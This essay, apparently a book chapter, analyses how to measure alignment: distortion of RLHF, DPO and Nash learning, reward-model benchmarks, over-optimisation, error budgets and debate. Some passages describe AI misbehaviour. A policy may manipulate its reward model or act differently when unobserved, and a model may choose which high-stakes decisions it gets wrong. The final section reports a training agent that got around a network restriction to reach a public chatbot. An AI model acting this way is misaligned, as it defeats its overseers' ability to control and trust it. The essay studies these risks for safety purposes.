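This is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to each user separately. The intended objective is the average utility over all users. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, though a higher β means less noise.

Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility difference, so β sets the scale on which differences can be detected. The better option has a 73% chance of being chosen when the difference is 1/β and more than a 99% chance when it is 5/β, so increasing the difference further barely changes the choices. The model also gives everyone the same β, so it can't distinguish a patient who cares a great deal but clicks carelessly from one who barely cares.

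Gölz and colleagues choose a value for β by supposing that a user picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. The odds of picking the better option are then 99 to 1, so β is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.60.

Suppose patients with this β choose between morning and evening sessions at two clinics. At each clinic, some patients value one kind of session at 1 and the other at 0. The rest value the first kind at 0 and the second at 0.1.

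| | City clinic | Village clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a strong preference | 18%, for evenings | 19.45%, for mornings |
| Patients with a mild preference | 82%, for mornings | 80.55%, for evenings |
| Share of choices that mornings win | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Average utility of mornings | 0.082 | 0.195 |
| Average utility of evenings | 0.18 | 0.081 |

In the city, the majority's mild preference wins, and patients lose more than half of the achievable average utility. In the village, mornings really are better. Patients make the same choices in both places, so collecting more choices wouldn't help tell the two cases apart.

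Mild preferences outweigh strong ones in the city because they affect choices more relative to their size. A preference of 0.1 moves the probability of a choice 11 percentage points away from 50%, while a preference ten times as strong moves it only 49 points.

Choices do not reveal the zero point either, although the ratio depends on it. If the city's majority valued mornings at 0.95 and evenings at 0.85, they would choose exactly as before, but the ratio would be 1.13 instead of 2.2.

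### The best possible guarantee

With two options, a method could limit the damage by choosing at random. Gölz and colleagues therefore use many options. A small minority values one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority slightly prefers all the others to it. They balance the groups so that every option wins half of its comparisons. The data then don't show which option the minority values, and with 100 options a random guess finds it 1% of the time.

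They prove that, if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

For β = 4.60, D is about 2.34. For large β, D is close to β/2, which the paper writes as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It doesn't give each answer a score. Instead, it looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. The proof resembles the one for l/u, here with β = 4.60:

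1. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility.
2. A utility difference of d moves a choice probability away from 50% by at least 0.49d and at most 1.15d. If a user values the Nash policy's answer at u and the other answer at v, the probability that she picks the Nash policy's answer is therefore at most 0.5 + 1.15u − 0.49v, whichever she prefers.
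3. Averaged over all users and answers, this limit must be at least 0.5. So 1.15 times the Nash policy's average utility is at least 0.49 times the best average utility, and the Nash policy achieves at least 43% of the best, or 1/2.34.

RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's choices, as if they all came from a single person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any scores, the reward function ranks answers by how often they beat a random answer from the comparison data, which is a voting rule called Borda. Without a KL limit, the system then always gives the top-ranked answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this setting.

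Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO without a KL limit is at most D², and that for large β it can be at least about β, twice the optimum. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper bound to 2D for the Borda rule when all options count equally, an improvement when D is above 2. The table uses the smaller bound.

| Chance of picking an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | β | Nash learning, largest distortion | RLHF or DPO without a KL limit, largest distortion |
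|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | at most 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | at most 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | at most 6.92 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because someone who always picks her favourite reveals nothing about how much she cares. However, it takes more choices to estimate the win rates accurately enough when those choices are noisy. The 1% in the example is an assumption, and the guarantee changes considerably if the true figure is 10% or 0.1%.

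### RLHF with a KL limit

Nash learning's distortion guarantee stays at D no matter how close a KL limit keeps the system to its reference policy. Gölz and colleagues show that under such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Suppose 96% of patients value a same-day visit at 1, a visit next week at 0.22 and a video call at 0, while the other 4% value only the video call, at 1. Nearly every comparison includes a same-day visit. The video call wins 4.9% of its comparisons with the same-day visit and next week's visit wins 4.6%, so RLHF gives the video call a higher reward than next week's visit. The reference policy almost never offers same-day visits, and the KL limit prevents the system from offering them much more often. The system therefore offers video calls, with an average utility of 0.04, when visits next week would give 0.21. In a direct comparison, 70% of choices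 would favour next week's visit over the video call, and Nash learning would use that information. In a similar example with β = 10, average utility falls short by a factor of about 500.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. The paper studies RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards. In a representative case, the distortion of this method is proportional to β × B, up to logarithmic factors. Here B limits the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the data and how often the reference policy gives it. If the data come from the reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible order of growth. This is a good reason for developers to collect comparisons between the reference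 policy's own answers.

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. They see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' choices, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### What the ratio compares with

Under a KL limit, the best achievable average utility means the best within that limit. Suppose the reference policy achieves 0.10, the best policy within the limit achieves 0.12, and the best policy overall achieves 0.90. A method that reaches 0.12 has a ratio of 1, though users get only 13% of the utility that the best policy overall would give them.

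Gölz and colleagues fix the limit in advance so that a method can't score a perfect 1 by always returning the reference policy. That would happen if they compared each trained policy with the best one that departs no further from the reference policy, because the reference policy would be compared only with itself.

The same problem arises when developers use a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, as they usually do. For Nash learning with a penalty, the paper guarantees that the trained policy achieves a share of the best average utility among policies that depart no further from the reference policy than it does. A penalty heavy enough to prevent almost all learning would also satisfy this guarantee. Developers should therefore report the improvement over the reference policy as well as the distortion.

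### Guarantees for groups

A good average result across a population can hide poor results for some people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) addresses this with a method that can give different users different answers. The developer names groups of users in advance, and the groups may overlap, so a patient might belong to both "over 65" and "works during the day". The system must know each user's groups, but it needs only one comparison from each user in training.

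The method keeps a separate probability distribution over answers for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions for her groups, and her choice updates all of them. As the number of comparisons grows, the upper bound on distortion for every named group approaches D, measured against the best single distribution for that group within the KL limit. Without further information about preferences, no method can guarantee a better factor than D.

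The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members want similar things. Suppose β = 4.60, members would average 0.80 if each got her favourite answer, and the best single distribution would give them an average of 0.78. With enough data, the method guarantees them about 0.75, compared with 0.33 from the general bound.

The number of comparisons needed rises slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population. With four possible answers, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5, β = 4.60 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 4 million comparisons to guarantee a distortion of 2.6 for a group that makes up a tenth of users and could average 0.7. The method may need far fewer in practice.

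Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on synthetic ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model generated using sixteen personas. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per rater. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
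| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Reference policy (all options equally likely) | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning left the worst-off group with higher distortion than the untrained reference policy, and the groupwise method was only slightly better than that policy. These results are for noiseless choices, where the theory gives no guarantee, but the groupwise method also beat Nash learning at β = 4. Brodkey and colleagues call the studies exploratory. They selected the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and didn't train a language model in either study. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups the developer didn't name.

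### Is average utility the right target?

At the city clinic, average utility favours evening sessions, which give 18% of patients everything they want and the other 82% nothing. Some people would say the majority was right to choose mornings, but a method with a distortion of 1 would always pick evenings.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the objection with two answers that have the same average utility: one is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning) multiplies people's utilities, so it ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Another approach, analyzed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), limits the harm that alignment may do to a person or group. Gölz and colleagues themselves describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient.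 Their groupwise guarantee doesn't fully answer the objection, because it still uses an average within each group.

A developer who prefers a more equal outcome needs richer data than one comparison per person. With only one each, a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same even split as one divided between two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

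## What tests of trained reward models measure

For a language model, Û is usually a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. Developers hold back some human comparisons of two answers from training and test the reward model on them. They usually report accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

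*RewardBench* (2024) made this a standard benchmark. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, where the worse one may have a bug or a wrong fact. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues made the test harder in *RewardBench 2* (2025). In most of its categories, the reward model must score the one correct answer out of four highest, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The best model they tested averaged 84%, but scored only 66% on prompts with precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

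Accuracy depends only on how answers are ranked, so changes of unit or zero point don't affect it, and nobody has to assign numerical values to U. But it gives every mistake the same weight, whether the two answers are almost equally good or one of them is disastrous.

### Equal accuracy, very different regret

The correct order of the clinic's four plans is A, B, C, D. Both reward models below rank three of the six possible pairs correctly.

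| | Order by learned value | Accuracy | Plan chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | A, D, C, B | 50% | A | 0 |
| Model Q | D, A, B, C | 50% | D | 80 |

Model P's mistakes are all among plans the system doesn't choose, while Model Q's are all about the plan the system chooses.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example with 10,000 schedules, suppose Û ranks the schedule full of invented patients first and the rest in the right order. It gets 99.98% of all pairs right, but the clinic gets the worst schedule. Another model might rank the second-best schedule last and the rest correctly. It gets only one fewer pair wrong, but its regret is zero because the best schedule is still first. A test on 500 random pairs would have a 90% chance of not including the schedule with invented patients.

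### Does accuracy predict how good the policy will be?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built from the same language model, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained each on comparisons with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each reward model in turn as U and the other nine as learned objectives, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a language model against each reward model in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the language model itself.

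Wen and colleagues define regret as a share of the range between the best and worst policies within a KL limit. This regret equals 1 minus the differential ratio. They couldn't compute these policies, so they instead divided the improvement from training on Û by the improvement from training on U with the same settings. This measure is closer to the clinic's improvement over current practice.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy is therefore a useful signal, but models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. The correlation also depended on the prompts. For PPO on mathematics prompts, the outcome correlated less with accuracy on mathematics (0.15) than with accuracy on safety prompts (0.31).

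If errors were just random noise, accuracy would be much more informative. Suppose intended values and errors follow independent bell curves with variances v and w. A share v/(v + w) of any gain in learned value is then real. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically how this share depends on accuracy, but there is also an exact formula:

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

An accuracy of 60% gives a real share of 10%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. This relationship doesn't explain some outliers in the best-of-n results. With one reward model as U, heavier optimisation hardly reduced intended value, but with another it reduced intended value for nearly every learned objective.

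### A perfectly accurate model can be a poor teacher

Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Policy gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely if it scores above the current average, by an amount that depends on the gap. Suppose a reward model ranks the clinic's plans in the right order but scores them 60.03, 60.02, 60.01 and 60.00. Best-of-n sampling picks plan A whenever it is among the candidates, but a policy trained in small steps barely changes.

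Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this holds generally. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, with the variance measured over the initial policy's answers. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying all the scores would fix the clinic example, but it doesn't help a reward model whose large score gaps are all between answers the policy almost never gives. The same reward model can therefore train one language model quickly and another very slowly.

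In their main experiment, they put the scores of six reward models on a common scale and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each. A larger reward model served as U. They made one of the six perfectly accurate but low in variance by shrinking the gaps between U's scores without changing their order. The table shows this model, two of the other five, and U.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
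|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| U itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Intended reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in intended reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six models are very few for a correlation, and one of them was designed so that accuracy would not predict improvement.

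In the 2ε + δ bound, low variance increases δ, the shortfall in optimising Û, but doesn't affect ε. For the first couple of passes, one imperfect reward model trained a better policy than U did. Wen and colleagues' ratio can therefore exceed 1, because training on U doesn't always give the best result in the time available. With longer training, intended reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models than under U, and could fall.

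### What newer benchmarks and studies found

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they had each of 113 reward models select one of 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the test results of their selected answers was 0.87.

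In the PPO tests, which used 17 reward models, benchmark scores only roughly predicted the quality of the trained policy. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with scores from 50 to 68 led to about the same result. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, such as two differently fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, even if the reward model had a top score. The paper therefore advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original benchmark were associated with worse results after training.

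Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative. The findings were similar with another set of prompts, another stand-in for U, and a GPT model as the judge. One likely reason Wen and colleagues found a stronger link is that their ten reward models differed only in label noise, whereas these 13 were more varied.

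Shang and colleagues explain the weak link by showing that some errors are harmless and some even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out giving the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on these exact values first makes the mediocre answer dominant, and progress then almost stops. If Û scores the mediocre answer at −1 instead, the policy learns the best answer directly. This error helps even though the additive error is 1.8, for which the 2ε bound allows a loss of 3.6, more than the whole range of values.

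They also tested a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training makes such answers less likely anyway. This version usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

Other work from 2026 reports closer agreement, at least within one domain or for one type of reward model:

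- *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before they judge. A score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with results after training on one data set, while accuracy alone predicted them weakly.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and claims a much higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have.
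- *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported significance levels imply that only nine reward models were compared, so the difference could easily be chance. The results also measured how closely the chosen answers matched the wording of counsellors' replies, which is a questionable stand-in for good counselling.

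Accuracy therefore seems a reasonable guide for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it can help rule out very poor models, but a developer still has to train a policy with each of the others to find out which works best.

### Over-optimisation curves

A single result after training doesn't show whether a little less optimisation would have been better. To find out, researchers need to score many policies by U, which is expensive if people do the scoring. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results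 with the gold model. Later studies, including the ones above, use the same kind of stand-in for human scorers.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average, followed these curves:

- For best-of-n, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. The gold score first rises at a rate set mainly by α, then falls because of the β term. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β).

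With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, where it is 1.25 standard deviations above the start. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers per prompt, the gold score has fallen to 1.16, although the proxy score is still rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to existing data. Larger proxies had a smaller β for best-of-n, so their gold scores fell more slowly. The theory of tails implies that independent bell-curve errors can't explain any fall in gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the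 proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. In place of the gold score, it used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

The original curves did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a relationship in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If intended values follow a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. In their model, the comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better. A KL limit of K also caps the improvement at √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of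 the two limits applies.

If every answer is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the first ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data allows only 37% more improvement. The result also suggests keeping the KL limit at or below about 13 when there are 300,000 comparisons, because a higher limit can't raise the ceiling any further and leaves more room for over-optimisation.

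Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%. The exact formula for that proxy is therefore uncertain, but both formulas predict very slow growth. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about unseen answers, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises to them. They only selected or reweighted existing answers, and left tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

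### What the stand-in can't show

Suppose Û is within 4 points of the gold model, and the gold model is within 10 points of U. Then Û is within 14 points of U, and the regret bound is 28. Experiments with a gold model provide evidence about the distance from Û to the gold model, but not about the distance from the gold model to U. A proxy that matches the gold model perfectly would show no error in these experiments, even though it could still be up to 10 points from U.

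Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may learn to imitate a gold model more easily than it would learn what people want.

Returning to human judges solves only part of the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so when one is wrong, the other tends to be wrong too. Tests with known answers avoid this for tasks such as mathematics, but they usually check only the final answer, not the steps that led to it.

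The table compares the tests with the measures from earlier sections. The last column lists what would remain unknown even if the stand-in were exactly right.

| Test | Closest measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A rank measure, averaged over the test items | How large the mistakes are, and whether optimisation will find them |
| Calibration | Average additive error, in probabilities of choice | The largest error |
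| Wen and colleagues' ratio | Share of the achievable improvement over the reference policy, a form of normalised regret | Results with another method or more optimisation |
| Over-optimisation curve | Intended value in standard deviations, and regret compared with the peak | Regret compared with the best possible policy |
| Results on standard tests | Intended value on those tasks, and regret compared with the best model tested | Everything the tasks leave out |

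A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often people prefer an answer. For example, people should prefer 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being preferred. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models also tend to score well on RewardBench 2. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration barely predicted the results of best-of-n (rank correlation 0.17) or PPO (0.06).

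None of these tests estimates the largest additive error or the multiplicative range from l to u, which the guarantees require. Looking for a reward model's weakest results comes closer. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that these worst-case scores predict a policy's performance better than averages do.

### The policy may not share the reward model's objective

A policy is a separate network from the reward model that trained it, and its behaviour may reflect different goals. In a mild example, Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, with half a point for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. It then behaved as if only the easy instruction counted, although the reward weighted both equally, and no comparison between Û and U would have revealed this.

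A more capable policy might also manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves may not hold for systems that can. Their largest policy had 6 billion parameters, and the one Aouad and colleagues used four years later had 4 billion, so the close fit of the later results to a smooth curve gives little reassurance about much stronger systems. Testing the policy's own answers can reveal some differences between its goals and what the reward model rewards, but only in the situations the testers try, and only if the policy behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

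## How much deviation could be accepted

Whether a regret of 6 points or a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable depends on how large a loss people would bear, how likely a loss of that size they would accept over a given period, and how many decisions the system will make in that time. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long argued such points in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

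### Errors add up over many decisions

Suppose a chain of clinics lets its system make a million booking decisions a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an error. The clinics should expect about 100 errors a year, and between 80 and 120 in most years. If each error costs 1,000 dollars to fix, the clinics can budget for about 100,000 dollars a year, or 10 cents per decision.

If an error is irreversible, such as a lost referral that lets a cancer spread, even one may be too many. With an error rate of p and N independent decisions, the chance of at least one error is

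1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

| Error rate per decision | Expected errors in a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |

A 1% chance of at least one error may be acceptable for one year but not for each of the next ten. To keep the chance at 1% over the decade, the clinics would need an error rate of 1 in a billion. They also couldn't confirm such low rates by watching the system work, because they would need about 300 years without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100 million.

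Whether errors are independent matters too, because all the clinics run the same software. Suppose the decisions are normally perfect, but each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an update makes all million of them wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100 a year, so a limit on expected errors treats this case the same as one with independent errors. But the clinics could pay for about 100 errors every year, while a single bill for a billion dollars would bankrupt them.

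### Forms a limit can take

A hypothetical clinic could use either of two scheduling systems. The best plan is worth 100 points, and current practice is worth 60. System X picks a plan worth 94 every week. System Y picks the best plan in 99 weeks out of 100, but in the remaining week it picks one worth −400 that leaves the clinic without emergency cover.

| Limit | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
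| Expected regret of at most 6 points a week | passes, at 6 | passes, at 5 |
| Regret above 10 points in at most 2% of weeks | passes, at 0% | passes, at 1% |
| Never worse than current practice | passes | fails |
| Never without emergency cover | the points don't show this | fails |

Expected regret suits losses that are frequent, small and reversible. It even favours Y, because 99 perfect weeks outweigh one terrible one.

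The second limit is a probability–error pair (ε, δ), under which regret may exceed ε with probability at most δ. Here δ is a probability, not the optimisation shortfall in the 2ε + δ bound. The limit controls how often large losses happen but not how large they are, so Y would still pass if its bad week were worth −40,000.

A floor set relative to current practice rules out Y, and the clinic can explain it to patients because they know what current practice is like. But it would also allow a system that delivers 61 points when 100 are available.

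An absolute ban on named outcomes avoids having to score how bad a disaster would be, but it covers only the disasters that someone has listed. In practice it also needs a maximum acceptable probability, because nobody can show that an outcome will never happen. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars of property damage in a single incident. That definition sets the size of the loss but not its acceptable probability.

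The clinic could combine these forms, with a budget for ordinary regret and a much stricter probability for each named disaster.

### What closer agreement costs

A stricter limit usually takes more effort to meet. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calculates this effort as the number of messages that people and AI systems must exchange before they agree.

In the simplest version, Alice is a human and Rob is an AI. There are M tasks, and task j has a finite set of possible states and a function f_j that gives each state a value from 0 to 1. Alice and Rob start with different beliefs about which state is the true one. They take turns to send messages, such as their current estimate of f_j, and after each message the recipient rules out the states that don't fit it. They have reached agreement when, for every task,

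P(|Alice's expected f_j − Rob's expected f_j| ≤ ε_j) > 1 − δ_j

If the functions are the values of M schedules, this also limits regret. When Alice and Rob agree to within ε on every schedule, Rob's top-rated schedule is at most 2ε worse than Alice's favourite by her own estimates, for the same reason as in the additive bound. Her estimates may be wrong, and agreement with Rob doesn't correct them.

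For N agents, Nayebi proves that the number of messages needed is at most of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of states in the largest task, ε is the smallest of the tolerances and δ is the total probability of failure. With one task and two agents, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). Tightening both ε and δ from 0.1 to 0.01 then raises the second term from 10,000 to 100 million.

The first term can be far larger. A task that takes 40 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 1.1 trillion states, so even very loose tolerances wouldn't make the bound practical. The D appears because the agents start with different beliefs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents with the same starting beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi considers shared starting beliefs unrealistic for people and AI systems, and unlikely even for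 two people.

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the first term and multiplies the second by eight. One reason is that the tasks share the permitted failure probability, so with 100 tasks and a total of 1%, each gets only 0.01%. Because the bound uses the smallest tolerance, one very strict objective raises the bound for all the others.

These are upper bounds, so a more efficient exchange might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes from it that nothing can speed up alignment once the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. These results assume perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. When the agents' computing power is limited and their messages are noisy, the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks.

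Nayebi treats the framework as a best case, so anything inefficient in it should be even less efficient in practice. I would put less weight on the trillion states, because the bound allows for tasks with no structure, but real schedules resemble one another and Alice can rule out millions of them in one sentence.

Nayebi also identifies conditions that make alignment more feasible, including ways to avoid an explosion in the number of states. The practical advice for whoever sets the limit is to keep the list of objectives short and reserve strict tolerances for the objectives that need them.

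### Average error and low stakes

Much of the theory of AI oversight offers guarantees about average error. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants to support such methods with asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that training with enough resources, such as good human data and computing time, produces a system with a specified property. These proofs usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is now the share of failures.

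Standard learning theory treats these failures as random. UK AISI warns that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls which decisions it gets wrong. Suppose 50 of the clinics' million yearly decisions are matters of life and death, and the system has a guaranteed error rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If errors are random, the chance of getting at least one of those 50 wrong is about 0.5%. A system that chose its errors could get all 50 wrong and still meet the guarantee, because it could be right 99.995% of the time.

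An average-error guarantee is therefore enough only when the stakes are low, meaning that no small number of decisions can do serious or irreversible harm. If no error can cost more than 1,000 dollars, then 100 errors cost at most 100,000 dollars, whichever decisions they affect, and the clinics can retrain the system as they find errors. The clinics can also lower the stakes themselves, for instance by holding every cancelled referral for two days so that a nurse can restore it.

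UK AISI says that it is far from being able to build safety cases on proofs of even the average guarantee. One obstacle is that in some debates, honesty can be intractably harder than deception. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to avoid this problem. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorems about this protocol show that the prover's claims are correct most of the time once neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The proof requires an estimator whose size depends on the desired error bound, among other things, and whether a smaller one could suffice is an open problem.

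Human judges also make errors, and UK AISI notes that their biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. A comment on the UK AISI post outlines a model of these errors proposed by Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI. The model assumes that humans are wrong on some unknown ε-fraction of questions drawn from a given distribution. The debate should check whether some choice of that fraction would reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if so.

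Suppose the majority answer to 1,000 equally likely questions decides a debate about a schedule, and ε is 1%, so any ten answers may be wrong. A result of 530 to 470 would stand, because reversing ten answers still leaves 520 to 480, but six reversals would overturn a result of 505 to 495. If the schedule is instead safe only when all 1,000 answers are "yes", a single mistake can change the verdict, so the debate should report uncertainty almost every time.

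The model allows for human errors that aren't random, which is an advance on averaging errors away. But someone must know that ε is at most 1% on the questions the debate will actually raise. According to the comment, this is still a big assumption about humans.

### Is value fragile?

Some people doubt that any noticeable deviation would be acceptable in a very powerful system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future shaped by all but one component of human values could be worth almost nothing. For example, an optimiser that shared every human value except an aversion to boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

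How much deviation is acceptable depends on how the objective's components combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If the total is 10 times their sum, a zero on one component still allows a total of 90 out of 100. If the total is 100 times their product, a single zero makes it 0. When all ten score 0.9, the total is 90 using the sum but about 35 using the product.

Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with the 2ε bound. If value is the product of its components, an objective that omits one component gives 100 points to a future worth 0, so its additive error is 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. The question is whether training leaves errors this large and the system optimises hard enough to reach them. As the results on omitted attributes showed, a strong optimiser drives an omitted component down when that frees resources for the others, while a weak one may leave it roughly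 unchanged.

One reply is that people can correct errors as they appear. OpenAI's response to an incident on 20 September 2026 gives this some support. An AI agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

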